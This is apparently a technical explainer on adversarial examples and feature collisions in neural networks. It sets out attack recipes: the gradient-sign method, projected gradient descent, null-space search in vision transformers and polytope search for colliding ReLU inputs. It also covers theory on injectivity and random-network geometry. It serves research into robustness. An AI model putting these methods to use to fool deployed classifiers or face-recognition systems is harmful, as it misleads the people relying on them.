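# Adversarial Examples and Near-Collisions in Neural Network Outputs

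## What are adversarial examples, collisions and near-collisions?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple steps, called layers. Training adjusts its numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Image classifiers, face-recognition systems and chatbots all use neural networks. These networks can fail in two opposite ways. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to care about, but enough to turn a correct output into a wrong one. A near-collision is a pair of inputs that a person would never confuse but that produce almost the same output. If the two outputs match exactly, the pair is a collision.

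The input to a network is a list of numbers. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The first layer computes a new list from the input, and each later layer computes another from the list before it, so a network with three layers is F(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). A classifier's last layer produces logits, which are raw scores, one per class. The classifier converts these into probabilities that add up to 1, and its label is the class with the highest probability. Some other networks produce an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input, and other software compares embeddings to judge, for example, whether two photos show the same face. The lists computed between the input and the output are called activations or, in a language model, hidden states.

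### Two disagreements about sameness

In both adversarial examples and near-collisions, a network groups inputs differently than a person would. In an adversarial example, the output changes even though a person sees the same thing in both inputs. In a near-collision, the output stays nearly the same even though a person sees two different things. Researchers call an output sensitive to a change in the input if the output changes too, and invariant if it doesn't. A good classifier needs both properties, since its output should stay the same when a dog turns its head but change when a goose replaces the dog. Adversarial examples show sensitivity to changes that don't matter, and near-collisions show invariance to changes that do.

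Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, altered a photo of a goose step by step until it looked like a Scottish terrier. An ordinarily trained classifier (one with no defence against such inputs) classified every version as "goose" with very high confidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found the same kind of failure when they produced images that look like noise to a person but that an ordinary network classifies as "cat" with more than 90% confidence.

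Near-collisions are easy to confuse with invariance-based adversarial examples. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an input altered, within a size limit, so that its correct label changes while the model's label does not. In one example, changing only 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but models with too much invariance still output "3". A near-collision has no limit on how much the inputs differ and doesn't require labels, so the inputs can be two prompts or two faces.

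### What a claim about near-collisions has to specify

A claim that two inputs nearly collide means little unless we specify which output to compare, how close its two values must be, and what counts as a difference between the inputs.

A shared label is the weakest form of collision. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, has only ten labels, while about 10^7,398 different images of 32 by 32 pixels are possible in an ordinary 8-bit file, so huge numbers of images must share a label. This is partly intended, since a classifier should label photos of two different dogs "dog". But if a dog and a goose share an embedding, software that uses only the embedding cannot tell them apart.

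If two inputs give the same activations at one layer of a network, they also agree at every later layer, as Li, Zhang and Malik (2019) point out in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*. (They took the word "collision" from hashing, the practice of reducing data to short fingerprints.) But inputs that agree at a later layer can still differ at earlier ones. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) built pairs of different prompts that call for the same next word. In the last layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of hidden states was still 4.2 apart, which is far from a collision, though comparing only the predicted words would have suggested one.

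A proof can use exact equality, but experiments need a tolerance because computers round numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues prove a theorem about exact collisions, but in their experiments they count a "practical collision" only if every coordinate of two hidden states agrees to a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸. Finding no practical collisions doesn't show how many pairs are close but outside that tolerance. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), a study of models trained on genetic sequences, instead measures how close two embeddings are by dividing the straight-line distance between them by the square root of the number of coordinates.

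Similarity scores are hard to interpret without reference values. CLIP is a model that embeds images and captions in one shared space, where a cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Salvatore and colleagues found that ordinary photos typically score only about 0.3 against a vague matching caption such as "an image of a cat". White noise scores about 0.25 against the same captions, so a difference of about 0.05 separates a matching photo from noise.

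Pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two inputs look. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photo with a pineapple, and separately added random noise of the same total size to the original. Both edited images are the same straight-line distance from the original, but only the pineapple edit removes the bird. Conversely, some of Li and colleagues' colliding images looked much alike even though they were 12 to 24% as far apart as arbitrary pairs of photos from ImageNet, a large image collection. They looked alike because they differed in fine detail that people see poorly.

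Theorists can simply define how different two inputs must be. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) uses inputs made of +1s and −1s and requires the two to differ in a fixed fraction of positions, whatever their length. A suitable distance is much harder to define for photographs. If a distance measure always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels, one could use it to classify any image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that building such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. In their experiments, they asked people to label the digits and counted a digit as changed only when more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

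### One linear score with both failures

A single linear score is enough to produce an adversarial example and a collision together. Take the photo with 3,072 values and let

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂,

where every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means "dog" and a negative one "goose".

Suppose we change every value by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an image file and hard to see. If we raise each value whose weight is positive and lower each value whose weight is negative, every change raises the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, and all 3,072 changes together raise it by 0.96. Making every change in the opposite direction lowers the score by 0.96. If we choose each direction by coin toss, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.017.

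*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument in general form. The shift is the step size times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so it grows with the number of inputs even if each input changes no more than before. With weights of the same size, the shift for a photo of 224 by 224 pixels would be about 47.

Other changes have no effect on the score. For example, raising one value by 0.5 and lowering another with the same weight by 0.5 leaves the score unchanged. In general, a change v has no effect when it is perpendicular to the weights, meaning w·v = w₁v₁ + … + w₃₀₇₂v₃₀₇₂ = 0. This is one equation in 3,072 unknowns, so its solutions form a 3,071-dimensional space, called the null space of the score. A change within this space can be as large as the range of pixel values permits.

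Suppose a photo of a dog scores +0.48 and a photo of a goose scores −0.48. Shifting every value in the dog photo by 8/255 against the sign of its weight produces a photo that still looks like the dog but scores about −0.48. (Values already at 0 or 1 may have no room to move, which slightly reduces the effect.) The altered photo is an adversarial example when compared with the original dog photo, and a collision when compared with the goose photo, provided the step is made slightly smaller than 8/255 so that the scores match exactly. The remaining difference between the altered photo and the goose photo is then orthogonal to the weights, so it doesn't affect the score.

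A classifier can also have one of these failures without the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) considers a classifier that returns the same answer for every input. No change to an input can flip its output, so it is perfectly stable by the usual test, yet every pair of inputs collides. This classifier is useless, but it shows that removing sensitivity does not fix invariance.

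A smooth network is approximately linear near any one input, even though real networks are not linear overall. Near that input, the gradient (the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input value) takes the place of the weights. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a level set (all the inputs to which a model assigns the same confidence for a class) is perpendicular to the gradient. Where the gradient is not zero, the level set has one dimension fewer than the input space, as in the example.

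Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, found both failures in ImageBind, a deployed model that embeds images alongside text and other media. Photos that looked identical had very different embeddings, and photos of unrelated things had nearly the same embedding. ImageBind classified the photos with matching embeddings alike, whatever they showed.

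### From the example to the standard attacks

The linear example already contains a recipe for attacking a network. Training measures error with a loss L, a number that is large when the output is wrong. For a small change η to the input,

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g·η,

where g is the gradient of the loss at x. An attacker who may move each value by at most ε wants to make g·η as large as possible. Each value contributes its own term gᵢηᵢ, independent of the rest, so the best move is the full ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ:

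x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

This is the gradient-sign attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced as the "fast gradient sign method". For a simple linear classifier, the formula gives the exact worst permitted change. Their classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by one step of the attack with ε = 0.25.

In a deep network the gradient at x is a reliable guide only near x, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and computes the gradient afresh after each:

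xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)).

Here α is the step length, and Π is the projection, which moves any value that differs from its original by more than ε back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This evidence does not rule out rare inputs with higher loss that gradient-based attacks fail to find.

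The attacker may choose any input within distance ε of the original, a region called the epsilon ball. When the limit applies to each value separately, as here, the ball is a cube. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly at every point of their epsilon balls. Nobody can check every point, since one ball can hold around 10^3,780 different 8-bit images, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. The published figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower.

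Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinarily trained network that classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test photos correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. They also judge that, after more than a decade of work, even defended networks remain far less robust than human vision. But robust accuracy only measures how a network behaves inside the ball around each test image. The goose and the terrier lie far outside each other's balls, so a network with perfect robust accuracy could still have any number of near-collisions.

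### Origins

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent with a distance limit and a projection step to get malicious PDF files past detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" late in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found one for every image they tried on every network they studied, and many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. Random noise that made handwritten digits barely readable left accuracy at 51%, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. The linear explanation and the gradient-sign attack followed in 2014, and for some years nearly all the research concerned sensitivity to small changes. The study of excessive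 invariance began in 2018, when Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed visibly different images to which a network gave identical probabilities for all 1,000 classes.

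## Which parts of a network make different inputs collide?

The linear score in the example has collisions because it reduces 3,072 numbers to one. Larger networks also reduce their inputs, and they contain weight matrices that cancel certain changes and activation functions that give the same output for a range of values. Most of this depends on the architecture, so anyone who knows a network's layer sizes can often prove that collisions exist without running the network.

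### Fewer outputs than inputs

A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 pixel values into ten logits, and any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs the same output. Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* from Brouwer's invariance of domain, a classical result of topology. It implies that a continuous function from a space of q dimensions to a space of M dimensions cannot be injective (give every input a different output) when M is smaller than q. The usual layers are all continuous, so the result applies to whole networks. It also applies to an autoencoder, which rebuilds an image at full size, because the image first passes through a narrow middle layer.

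The Borsuk–Ulam theorem shows that some colliding inputs differ a great deal, which invariance of domain does not show. According to the theorem, any continuous map from the surface of an (n+1)-dimensional ball to n numbers gives the same value at some pair of opposite points. This applies to 32 by 32 images made of eleven vertical stripes, each a uniform shade of grey. The images with at least one pure black or pure white stripe form the surface of an eleven-dimensional cube centred on mid-grey, which serves as well as a ball, and the point opposite an image is its photographic negative. Any continuous classifier with ten logits therefore gives exactly the same logits to at least one of these images and its negative, even though at least one stripe is pure black in one and pure white in the other. Training can change which striped image collides with its negative, but it can't prevent such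 a collision.

Both theorems treat pixel values as real numbers, whereas image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255 and computers round logits. Exact collisions must still exist between these files, because there are far more possible images than outputs. A CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits and ten 32-bit logits take up 320, so roughly 10^7,398 possible images share at most about 10^96 possible outputs. On average, more than 10^7,300 images share each output. Nearly all of these images look like noise, so the count doesn't show that any two recognisable photos collide. The count is different for a language model, which maps a discrete prompt to a hidden state of thousands of numbers, so the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't conflict with these results.

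### Why later layers cannot undo a collision

Two inputs that collide at one layer also agree at every later layer if the later layers receive the same values for both inputs and compute without randomness, as they do in ordinary use. Many networks have skip connections, which can prevent this agreement because they carry activations past one or more layers. A U-Net, a design common in medical imaging, passes early activations straight to its late layers, so two scans that collide only in its narrow middle can still have different outputs.

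Near-collisions are less durable than exact collisions. A layer that can triple distances can widen a gap of 0.01 between two sets of activations to 0.03, and ten such layers could in principle widen it to about 590. Two inputs that nearly collide early in a network may therefore have clearly different outputs.

### Null spaces of weight matrices

Most layers begin by multiplying their input by a weight matrix W. Adding a vector v to the input leaves the product unchanged exactly when Wv = 0, and the set of all such v is the null space of W. If W maps q numbers to p numbers, the dimension of the null space is q minus the rank of W, which is the number of linearly independent rows. The rank is at most p, so the null space has at least q − p dimensions.

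Vision transformers, for example, cut an image into square patches and multiply each patch by the same matrix. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours holds 768 values. If the matrix turns them into 384 numbers, its null space has at least 768 − 384 = 384 dimensions. The patches don't overlap, so an attacker can change each one separately. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches, so an attacker can change it along at least 75,264 of its 150,528 dimensions, or half, without affecting the network's output.

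Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, computed the null spaces of several trained models:

| Model | Patch size | Values in | Numbers out | Null space dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
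| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-base | 8 × 8 | 192 | 768 | 0 |
| ViT-large | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

Where the matrix has fewer outputs (p) than inputs (q), the measured null space has exactly q − p dimensions. ViT-base with 16 by 16 patches has a square matrix, so the size of its null space depends on the trained weights. Liu and colleagues found 2 dimensions, while Ozbulak and colleagues report 13 for a ViT-Base model. The two groups may have used different weights or a different cut-off for counting a number as zero. The cut-off matters little in practice, since a change the matrix shrinks almost to nothing still produces a near-collision.

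Ozbulak and colleagues turn the null space into a method, which they call Null-space search. They compute a set of basis vectors for the null space of the first weight matrix, pick one of them, φ, and form

x′ = x + βφ,

where β sets the size of the change. The search needs no labels, gradients or trial and error, and one vector φ works for every input. In a vision transformer, an attacker can choose a different φ and β for each patch and so ruin one part of a picture while leaving the rest alone. The method can also start from an adversarial example, which then has countless variants with the same wrong output.

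The same researchers surveyed 19 networks for classifying images, outlining objects and locating them. All 19 had some weight matrices with a null space, and in 15 the first matrix had one. Only a null space in the first matrix gives collisions immediately. For a later matrix, an attacker must also find an input whose activations differ by a vector v in that matrix's null space, which requires solving a non-linear equation that may have no solution.

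Ozbulak and colleagues' figures for convolutional networks need more caution. A convolutional layer applies one small weight matrix to many overlapping windows of an image. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, this matrix turns each window of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 values, into 64 numbers. Ozbulak and colleagues report that the matrix has an 84-dimensional null space. But neighbouring windows share pixels, so a change that has no effect in one window will usually have an effect in the next. For a 224 by 224 photo, the whole layer turns 150,528 values into 802,816, so counting dimensions gives no reason to expect any null space. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, prove that a single convolution filter whose output is as large as its input has no null space for almost every choice of weights.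 Ozbulak and colleagues do show a visibly distorted image and report that its ResNet-50 output matches the original's, but the count of 84 doesn't establish that such an image exists. Their argument holds for vision transformers and for networks whose first layer connects every unit to every pixel.

### Pixel limits and rounding

A null-space change can mathematically be arbitrarily large, but pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. Li and Short worked within this limit using a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images. The network's first layer turns 784 pixels into 32 numbers, which leaves a null space of 752 dimensions. They split each image into a part inside the null space, which has no effect on the output, and a part perpendicular to it, which determines the output. Then they combined the null-space part of a 7 with the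 perpendicular part of a 2. To leave room within the pixel range, they first reduced the 2 to a fifth of its contrast. They had trained the network on dimmed digits as well as ordinary ones. The result looked like a noisy 7, and the network labelled it "2" with 99.9% confidence.

In exact arithmetic, this image collides with the dimmed 2. A test on clothing photos supports this. The network labeled an image that looked like trousers but contained the perpendicular part of a shirt as "shirt" with 86.4% confidence, the same confidence it gave the dimmed shirt alone.

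Saving an image as an 8-bit file adds a rounding error of at most half a brightness step, or 1/510, to each value. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) models this error as random noise that is separate from the change to the image. Under that model, the rounding error across a patch of 768 values has a typical length of about 0.03. A null-space change of 0.1 in every value has a length of about 2.8, nearly 90 times as much, so the visible change survives almost intact. The rounding error usually falls partly outside the null space, which turns an exact collision into a near-collision. In the linear example from earlier, rounding would typically shift the score by about 0.0006, compared with scores of ±0.48 for the dog and the goose.

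Rounding matters more for very small changes because it can erase them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that rounding rarely affected gradient-sign attacks that changed values by 10%, but mattered for attacks with much smaller changes. Null-space collisions can use large changes, which rounding is less likely to erase. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* studies the separate computational problem of finding exact collisions among inputs that may take only a few fixed values.

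### Activation functions that flatten their input

A layer multiplies its input by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and usually applies an activation function to each resulting number, called a pre-activation. The best-known activation function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Since ReLU turns both −1 and −100 into 0, it can make different inputs collide even when the weight matrix has no null space.

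In a two-unit ReLU layer whose pre-activations equal its two inputs, the input (2, −1) gives the output (2, 0). Every other input (2, t) with t at most 0, such as (2, −100), gives the same output. These colliding inputs form a ray, which is one-dimensional and unbounded.

Li and colleagues extend this to a layer of any size. Suppose the layer has d inputs and N units, and unit i has weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ. Let zᵢ be the pre-activation of unit i for a chosen target input. Another input x collides with the target exactly when

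- wᵢ·x + bᵢ = zᵢ for every unit with zᵢ > 0, and
- wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ 0 for every unit with zᵢ ≤ 0.

Each equality confines x to a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions, and each inequality confines it to one side of such a surface. Together they define a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that may extend forever in some directions. Because the region is convex, any point on the straight line between two colliding inputs in it also collides.

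If N₊ units are active (have positive pre-activations), there are N₊ equalities. Each removes at most one dimension, so at least d − N₊ remain. The inequalities limit how far x can move, but they don't remove more dimensions if every inactive unit's pre-activation is strictly below zero for the target. In the two-unit example, d is 2 and N₊ is 1, which gives the one-dimensional ray.

ReLU therefore allows more collisions than the null space alone. Li and colleagues tested an MNIST network whose first layer has 784 inputs and 256 units, so its weight matrix has a null space of at least 784 − 256 = 528 dimensions. If half the units are inactive for a given digit, only 128 equalities apply, and the polytope has at least 656 dimensions. A second layer with 256 inputs and 256 units might have no null space, but with half its units inactive it would still have a polytope of at least 128 dimensions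 in the space of first-layer activations. Some points in that polytope may not correspond to an actual image.

Flattening can build up over several layers. Carlsson (2019), in *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks*, traced inputs through two ReLU networks with two units per layer, one three layers deep and the other six. In both, most of the plotted input region mapped to the single output (0, 0).

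### Searching for the corners of a polytope

Li and colleagues searched for such regions in trained networks. Listing all the corners of a polytope is impractical in hundreds of dimensions, so they looked for only a few. Any weighted average of those corners also lies in the polytope, so a few corners are enough to generate infinitely many colliding inputs.

To find a corner, they pick one inactive unit i and use gradient descent on the pixels to push its pre-activation as far below zero as possible. They hold the other units in place by minimising

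α · ½ Σ (zⱼ(u) − zⱼ)² + β · [zᵢ(u) + Σ |zₖ(u)|].

Here u is the image under construction, and zⱼ(u) is its pre-activation at unit j. The first sum runs over the active units and keeps them close to their values for the target. The second runs over the remaining inactive units and keeps them near zero, and α and β set the balance between the two goals. Choosing a different unit i leads to a different corner. The method searches over images directly, so the activations it finds always come from an actual image. It gives near-collisions rather than exact ones, because gradient descent only brings the active units close to their target values.

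On the MNIST network, which classified 96.64% of test digits correctly, Li and colleagues found two sets of five corners for one target, a handwritten 7. One search started from the target and led to images that still looked like 7s, while the other started from a different digit and led to images that were clearly not 7s. They then drew 2,000 random mixtures of the corners from each set, and the network labelled all of them "7" with a confidence that rounded to 1.0. The corners were 12 to 13% as far apart as ordinary MNIST images.

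They repeated the experiment on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, at its first fully connected layer. The corners of each polytope were the earlier look-alike images, which were 12 to 24% as far apart as ordinary photos. All 2,000 mixtures from each polytope again kept the target's class, with confidence between 0.963 and 0.996. Mixtures of five corners cover only a four-dimensional slice of a region that may have hundreds of dimensions or more, so these tests confirm that such regions exist but don't measure their full extent.

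Many of these corners look alike to people, but the collisions aren't necessarily harmless, because they also occur when the differences are easier to see. Li and colleagues restricted the search to blends of real image patches, drawn from a stock of about 37 million, which forces coarser and more visible differences. Starting from a photo of a church, they found one set of images that collided with the church and another that collided with a cleaver. The corners were now 23 to 26% as far apart as ordinary photos, and all the mixtures they sampled still kept the target's class, though average confidence fell to 0.88 for the church and 0.80 for the cleaver. The corners can also look different from the target, as none of the cleaver's corners looks like a cleaver.

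Li and colleagues argue that more training data cannot remove these polytopes, because they come from ReLU itself. They are right that the polytopes exist whenever fewer than d units are active. But the weights determine where the flat sides lie, and therefore whether a polytope contains anything a person would recognise as a different object.

### Saturation

Some activation functions never give two numbers exactly the same output, but they level off, so some outputs are nearly identical. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns 10 into 0.99995 and 20 into 0.999999998, a difference of less than 0.00005. Tanh, a similar function, levels off at −1 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) and tanh(20) both round to exactly 1, so a near-collision in theory becomes an exact one on a computer. Li and colleagues note that their method also works approximately for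 any function that levels off, including ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that does so only for negative numbers.

GELU, a common activation function in transformers, isn't one-to-one. As its input falls below zero, its output dips to about −0.17 and then rises back towards zero, so pairs of different negative numbers share an output.

Leaky ReLU avoids flat regions by multiplying negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. With a slope of 0.01, it turns −1 into −0.01 and −100 into −1. A layer with this function is injective whenever its weight matrix has no null space, so different inputs to the layer never collide exactly. They can still nearly collide, because a smaller slope brings the outputs for negative numbers closer together. With a slope of one in a million, the outputs for −1 and −100 differ by less than 0.0001. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via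 Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) describes this as a trade-off in which one-to-one activation functions remove exact invariance but make the inverse unstable.

### How wide must a ReLU layer be?

A ReLU layer can be injective if it has enough units. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact condition for a layer with n inputs and no biases. For every input x, the weight vectors of the units with pre-activations of zero or more must span all n dimensions, so that any change in x changes at least one of these pre-activations. When no pre-activation is exactly zero, this requires at least n active units.

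The layer therefore needs at least two units per input dimension. A unit that is active for x is inactive for −x, so the n units needed for x and the n needed for −x are all different. Two per dimension are also enough with well-chosen weights. A layer that outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) turns (2, −1) into (2, 0) and (0, 1), and subtracting the second pair from the first recovers (2, −1). This fixes the two-unit example but doubles the layer's width.

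A layer with random weights needs more units to avoid collisions. Suppose each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution, as is common before training. A typical n-dimensional input activates half the units, so 2n units would supply the n active units needed. But a single input with too few active units breaks injectivity, and someone looking for a collision can choose that input after seeing the weights. With slightly fewer than 2n random units, there is almost always an input that activates none of them. If the layer has another 2n units, that input activates about half of these, so roughly n units are active in total. A random layer with fewer than 4n units is therefore almost certain to have collisions when n is large.

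Puthawala and colleagues proved that large random ReLU layers are almost never injective (meaning no two inputs give the same output) at 3.3 units per input or fewer, and almost always injective at 10.5 or more. Later work lowered the upper figure to 9.091. Two predictions followed for a sharp threshold between these bounds. One used the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a set, and put the threshold at about 8.34. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2024) put it at about 6.698, using non-rigorous methods from the statistical physics of disordered materials. The paper also proved that random layers are almost always injective above about 7.65 units per input, which ruled out 8.34.

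*The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, October 2026) proves that there is a sharp threshold for injectivity. As the input dimension n grows with the number of units per input dimension held fixed, the probability that the layer is injective tends to 0 below the threshold and to 1 above it. The paper also proves the formula that Maillard and colleagues had conjectured for the smallest number of active units per input dimension, taken over all inputs. The threshold is the number of units per input dimension at which this minimum reaches one. At seven units per input dimension, a calculation in exact arithmetic shows that the minimum exceeds 1.06, so the threshold is below seven. The proof also shows that the threshold is at least four. Numerical evaluations of the formula, which have no guaranteed error bound, put it near 6.698.

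Later layers can expand by less than the first and still keep different inputs apart, because the outputs of a ReLU layer occupy only a small part of the space available to them, and the next layer only has to keep those outputs apart. In *Deep ReLU networks*, Stojnic (2024) estimated that about 6.70, 8.27, 9.49 and 10.12 outputs per original input are enough after one, two, three and four layers. Applying the first layer's requirement again at each layer would take 6.7⁴, or about 2,000, outputs per original input after four layers.

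We can infer little about trained networks from these thresholds, because training makes the weights depend on one another. A layer with structured weights may need only two units per input to be injective. ResNet-50's first layer has about 5.3 outputs per input, which would be too few for independent random weights but may be enough for trained convolution filters. Trained layers also have biases. Puthawala and colleagues show that a unit with a negative bias contributes nothing to injectivity over all possible inputs, so a trained layer could need more units than a layer in the random model.

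The thresholds also apply to all real-valued inputs, including ones no camera could produce. A layer that copies its inputs and applies ReLU is not injective in general, but it gives different outputs for any two different inputs whose values are all positive. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) shows that injectivity depends on the weights, the biases and the set of allowed inputs together, so a layer may have collisions for some inputs but none within the range of real data. A wide first layer also cannot prevent collisions at the output of a classifier whose later layers reduce everything to ten logits.

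Nor does injectivity rule out near-collisions. For any injective ReLU layer without biases, Puthawala and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant C such that

distance between outputs ≥ C × distance between inputs.

The constant C depends on the weights and can be very small. If C is 0.001, the guarantee still allows two inputs that are 10 apart to have outputs only 0.01 apart.

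## What do random initialisation and training add?

A network's architecture can guarantee that collisions exist, but its weights determine which inputs collide. Before training, the weights are random, and in a deep ReLU network this makes the activations of almost all inputs point in nearly the same direction. Training then separates the classes, but only as far as needed to fit the labels.

### Angles between inputs in a random network

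To see how similar two hidden vectors u and v are, we can use the cosine of the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (u·v) / (length of u × length of v).

A cosine of 1 means u and v point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. If u and v also have the same length, a cosine close to 1 means the distance between them is small compared with that length.

Suppose we draw each weight of a layer from a normal distribution with mean zero and leave out the biases. For two vectors at angle θ, the pre-activations at any one unit are then two normal random numbers with correlation cos θ. A wide layer contains many such pairs, so its averages come close to their expected values. The new angle θ′ after ReLU is given by

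cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π,

with angles in radians. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, derive this rule and study its consequences.

Two inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0. The cosine rises to 1/π (about 0.318) after one layer, 0.494 after two and 0.605 after three. After ten layers it is about 0.87, an angle of 29 degrees, and after a hundred layers the angle is about 5 degrees. If the two inputs had the same length, their activations are then less than a tenth of that length apart.

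This happens because ReLU never gives a negative output, so the activations of any two inputs share a positive average. When a pre-activation follows the standard normal distribution, its ReLU output averages 0.399 and the square of the output averages 0.5. Inputs at right angles have independent pre-activations, so the product of their outputs averages 0.399², or 0.159. Dividing by 0.5 gives the cosine of 0.318, and each later layer raises the cosine further.

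In this infinitely wide model, the angle eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. Jakub and Nica show that a layer with n units shrinks a small angle by a further fraction of about 1/n, which makes the decline exponential. With 256 units per layer, this extra shrinkage exceeds that of the infinitely wide model once the angle falls below about 2 degrees. Their predictions closely matched simulations of 5,000 random networks of that width.

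They also trained 45 architectures on MNIST, clothing photos and CIFAR-10, ten times each. Architectures with smaller predicted angles before training tended to have lower test accuracy afterwards. Each network saw the training data only once, so the result may reflect slow early learning rather than a lasting disadvantage.

### Order and chaos

Not all random networks bring inputs together. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, found that random deep networks have an ordered phase and a chaotic phase. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, describe the boundary between these phases with a number, χ. When the cosine between two inputs is just below 1, the next layer multiplies its distance from 1 by χ.

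In the ordered phase, where χ is below 1, the gap closes and all inputs end up aligned, so the network tends towards near-collisions. In the chaotic phase, where χ is above 1, even nearly identical inputs drift apart, so the network is sensitive to tiny changes. The ReLU network above is on the boundary, where χ is 1, so its angles shrink slowly. With tanh, the phase depends on the sizes of the random weights and biases. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains that large biases lead to order because every input receives the same biases, which outweigh the differences between inputs.

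Networks initialised far from the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases are hard to train. Gradients shrink towards zero as they pass back through the layers in the ordered phase, and grow very large in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that training worked only when the depth was not much greater than the number of layers over which the cosine settles to its final value. A network in practical use is therefore unlikely to have started with all its inputs almost perfectly aligned.

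### Activation functions with zero mean

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) identify the activation functions for which a wide random network treats different inputs almost independently. The function must be nonlinear, and its average output must be zero when its input follows the standard normal distribution. Tanh meets both conditions. ReLU and GELU fail the second, but subtracting their average outputs (about 0.399 for ReLU and 0.282 for GELU) corrects this.

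The proof follows the cosine k from one layer to the next. With inputs of equal length, no biases and weights scaled to keep the size of the activations steady, the next cosine is

C(k) = p₀ + p₁k + p₂k² + p₃k³ + …

The coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. The constant p₀ is the square of σ's average divided by the average of σ². For ReLU this is the 0.318 found above, so even inputs at right angles gain a positive cosine. If σ has an average of zero, p₀ is zero. If σ is also nonlinear, at least one higher power of k has a positive coefficient. These powers are smaller than k when k is between 0 and 1, so each layer brings the cosine closer to zero. A similar argument covers negative cosines. A purely linear function such as σ(z) = z leaves every cosine unchanged.

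For example, if two inputs start with a cosine similarity of 0.5, two layers of plain ReLU raise it to 0.609 and then 0.684, while two layers of shifted ReLU lower it to 0.426 and then 0.356.

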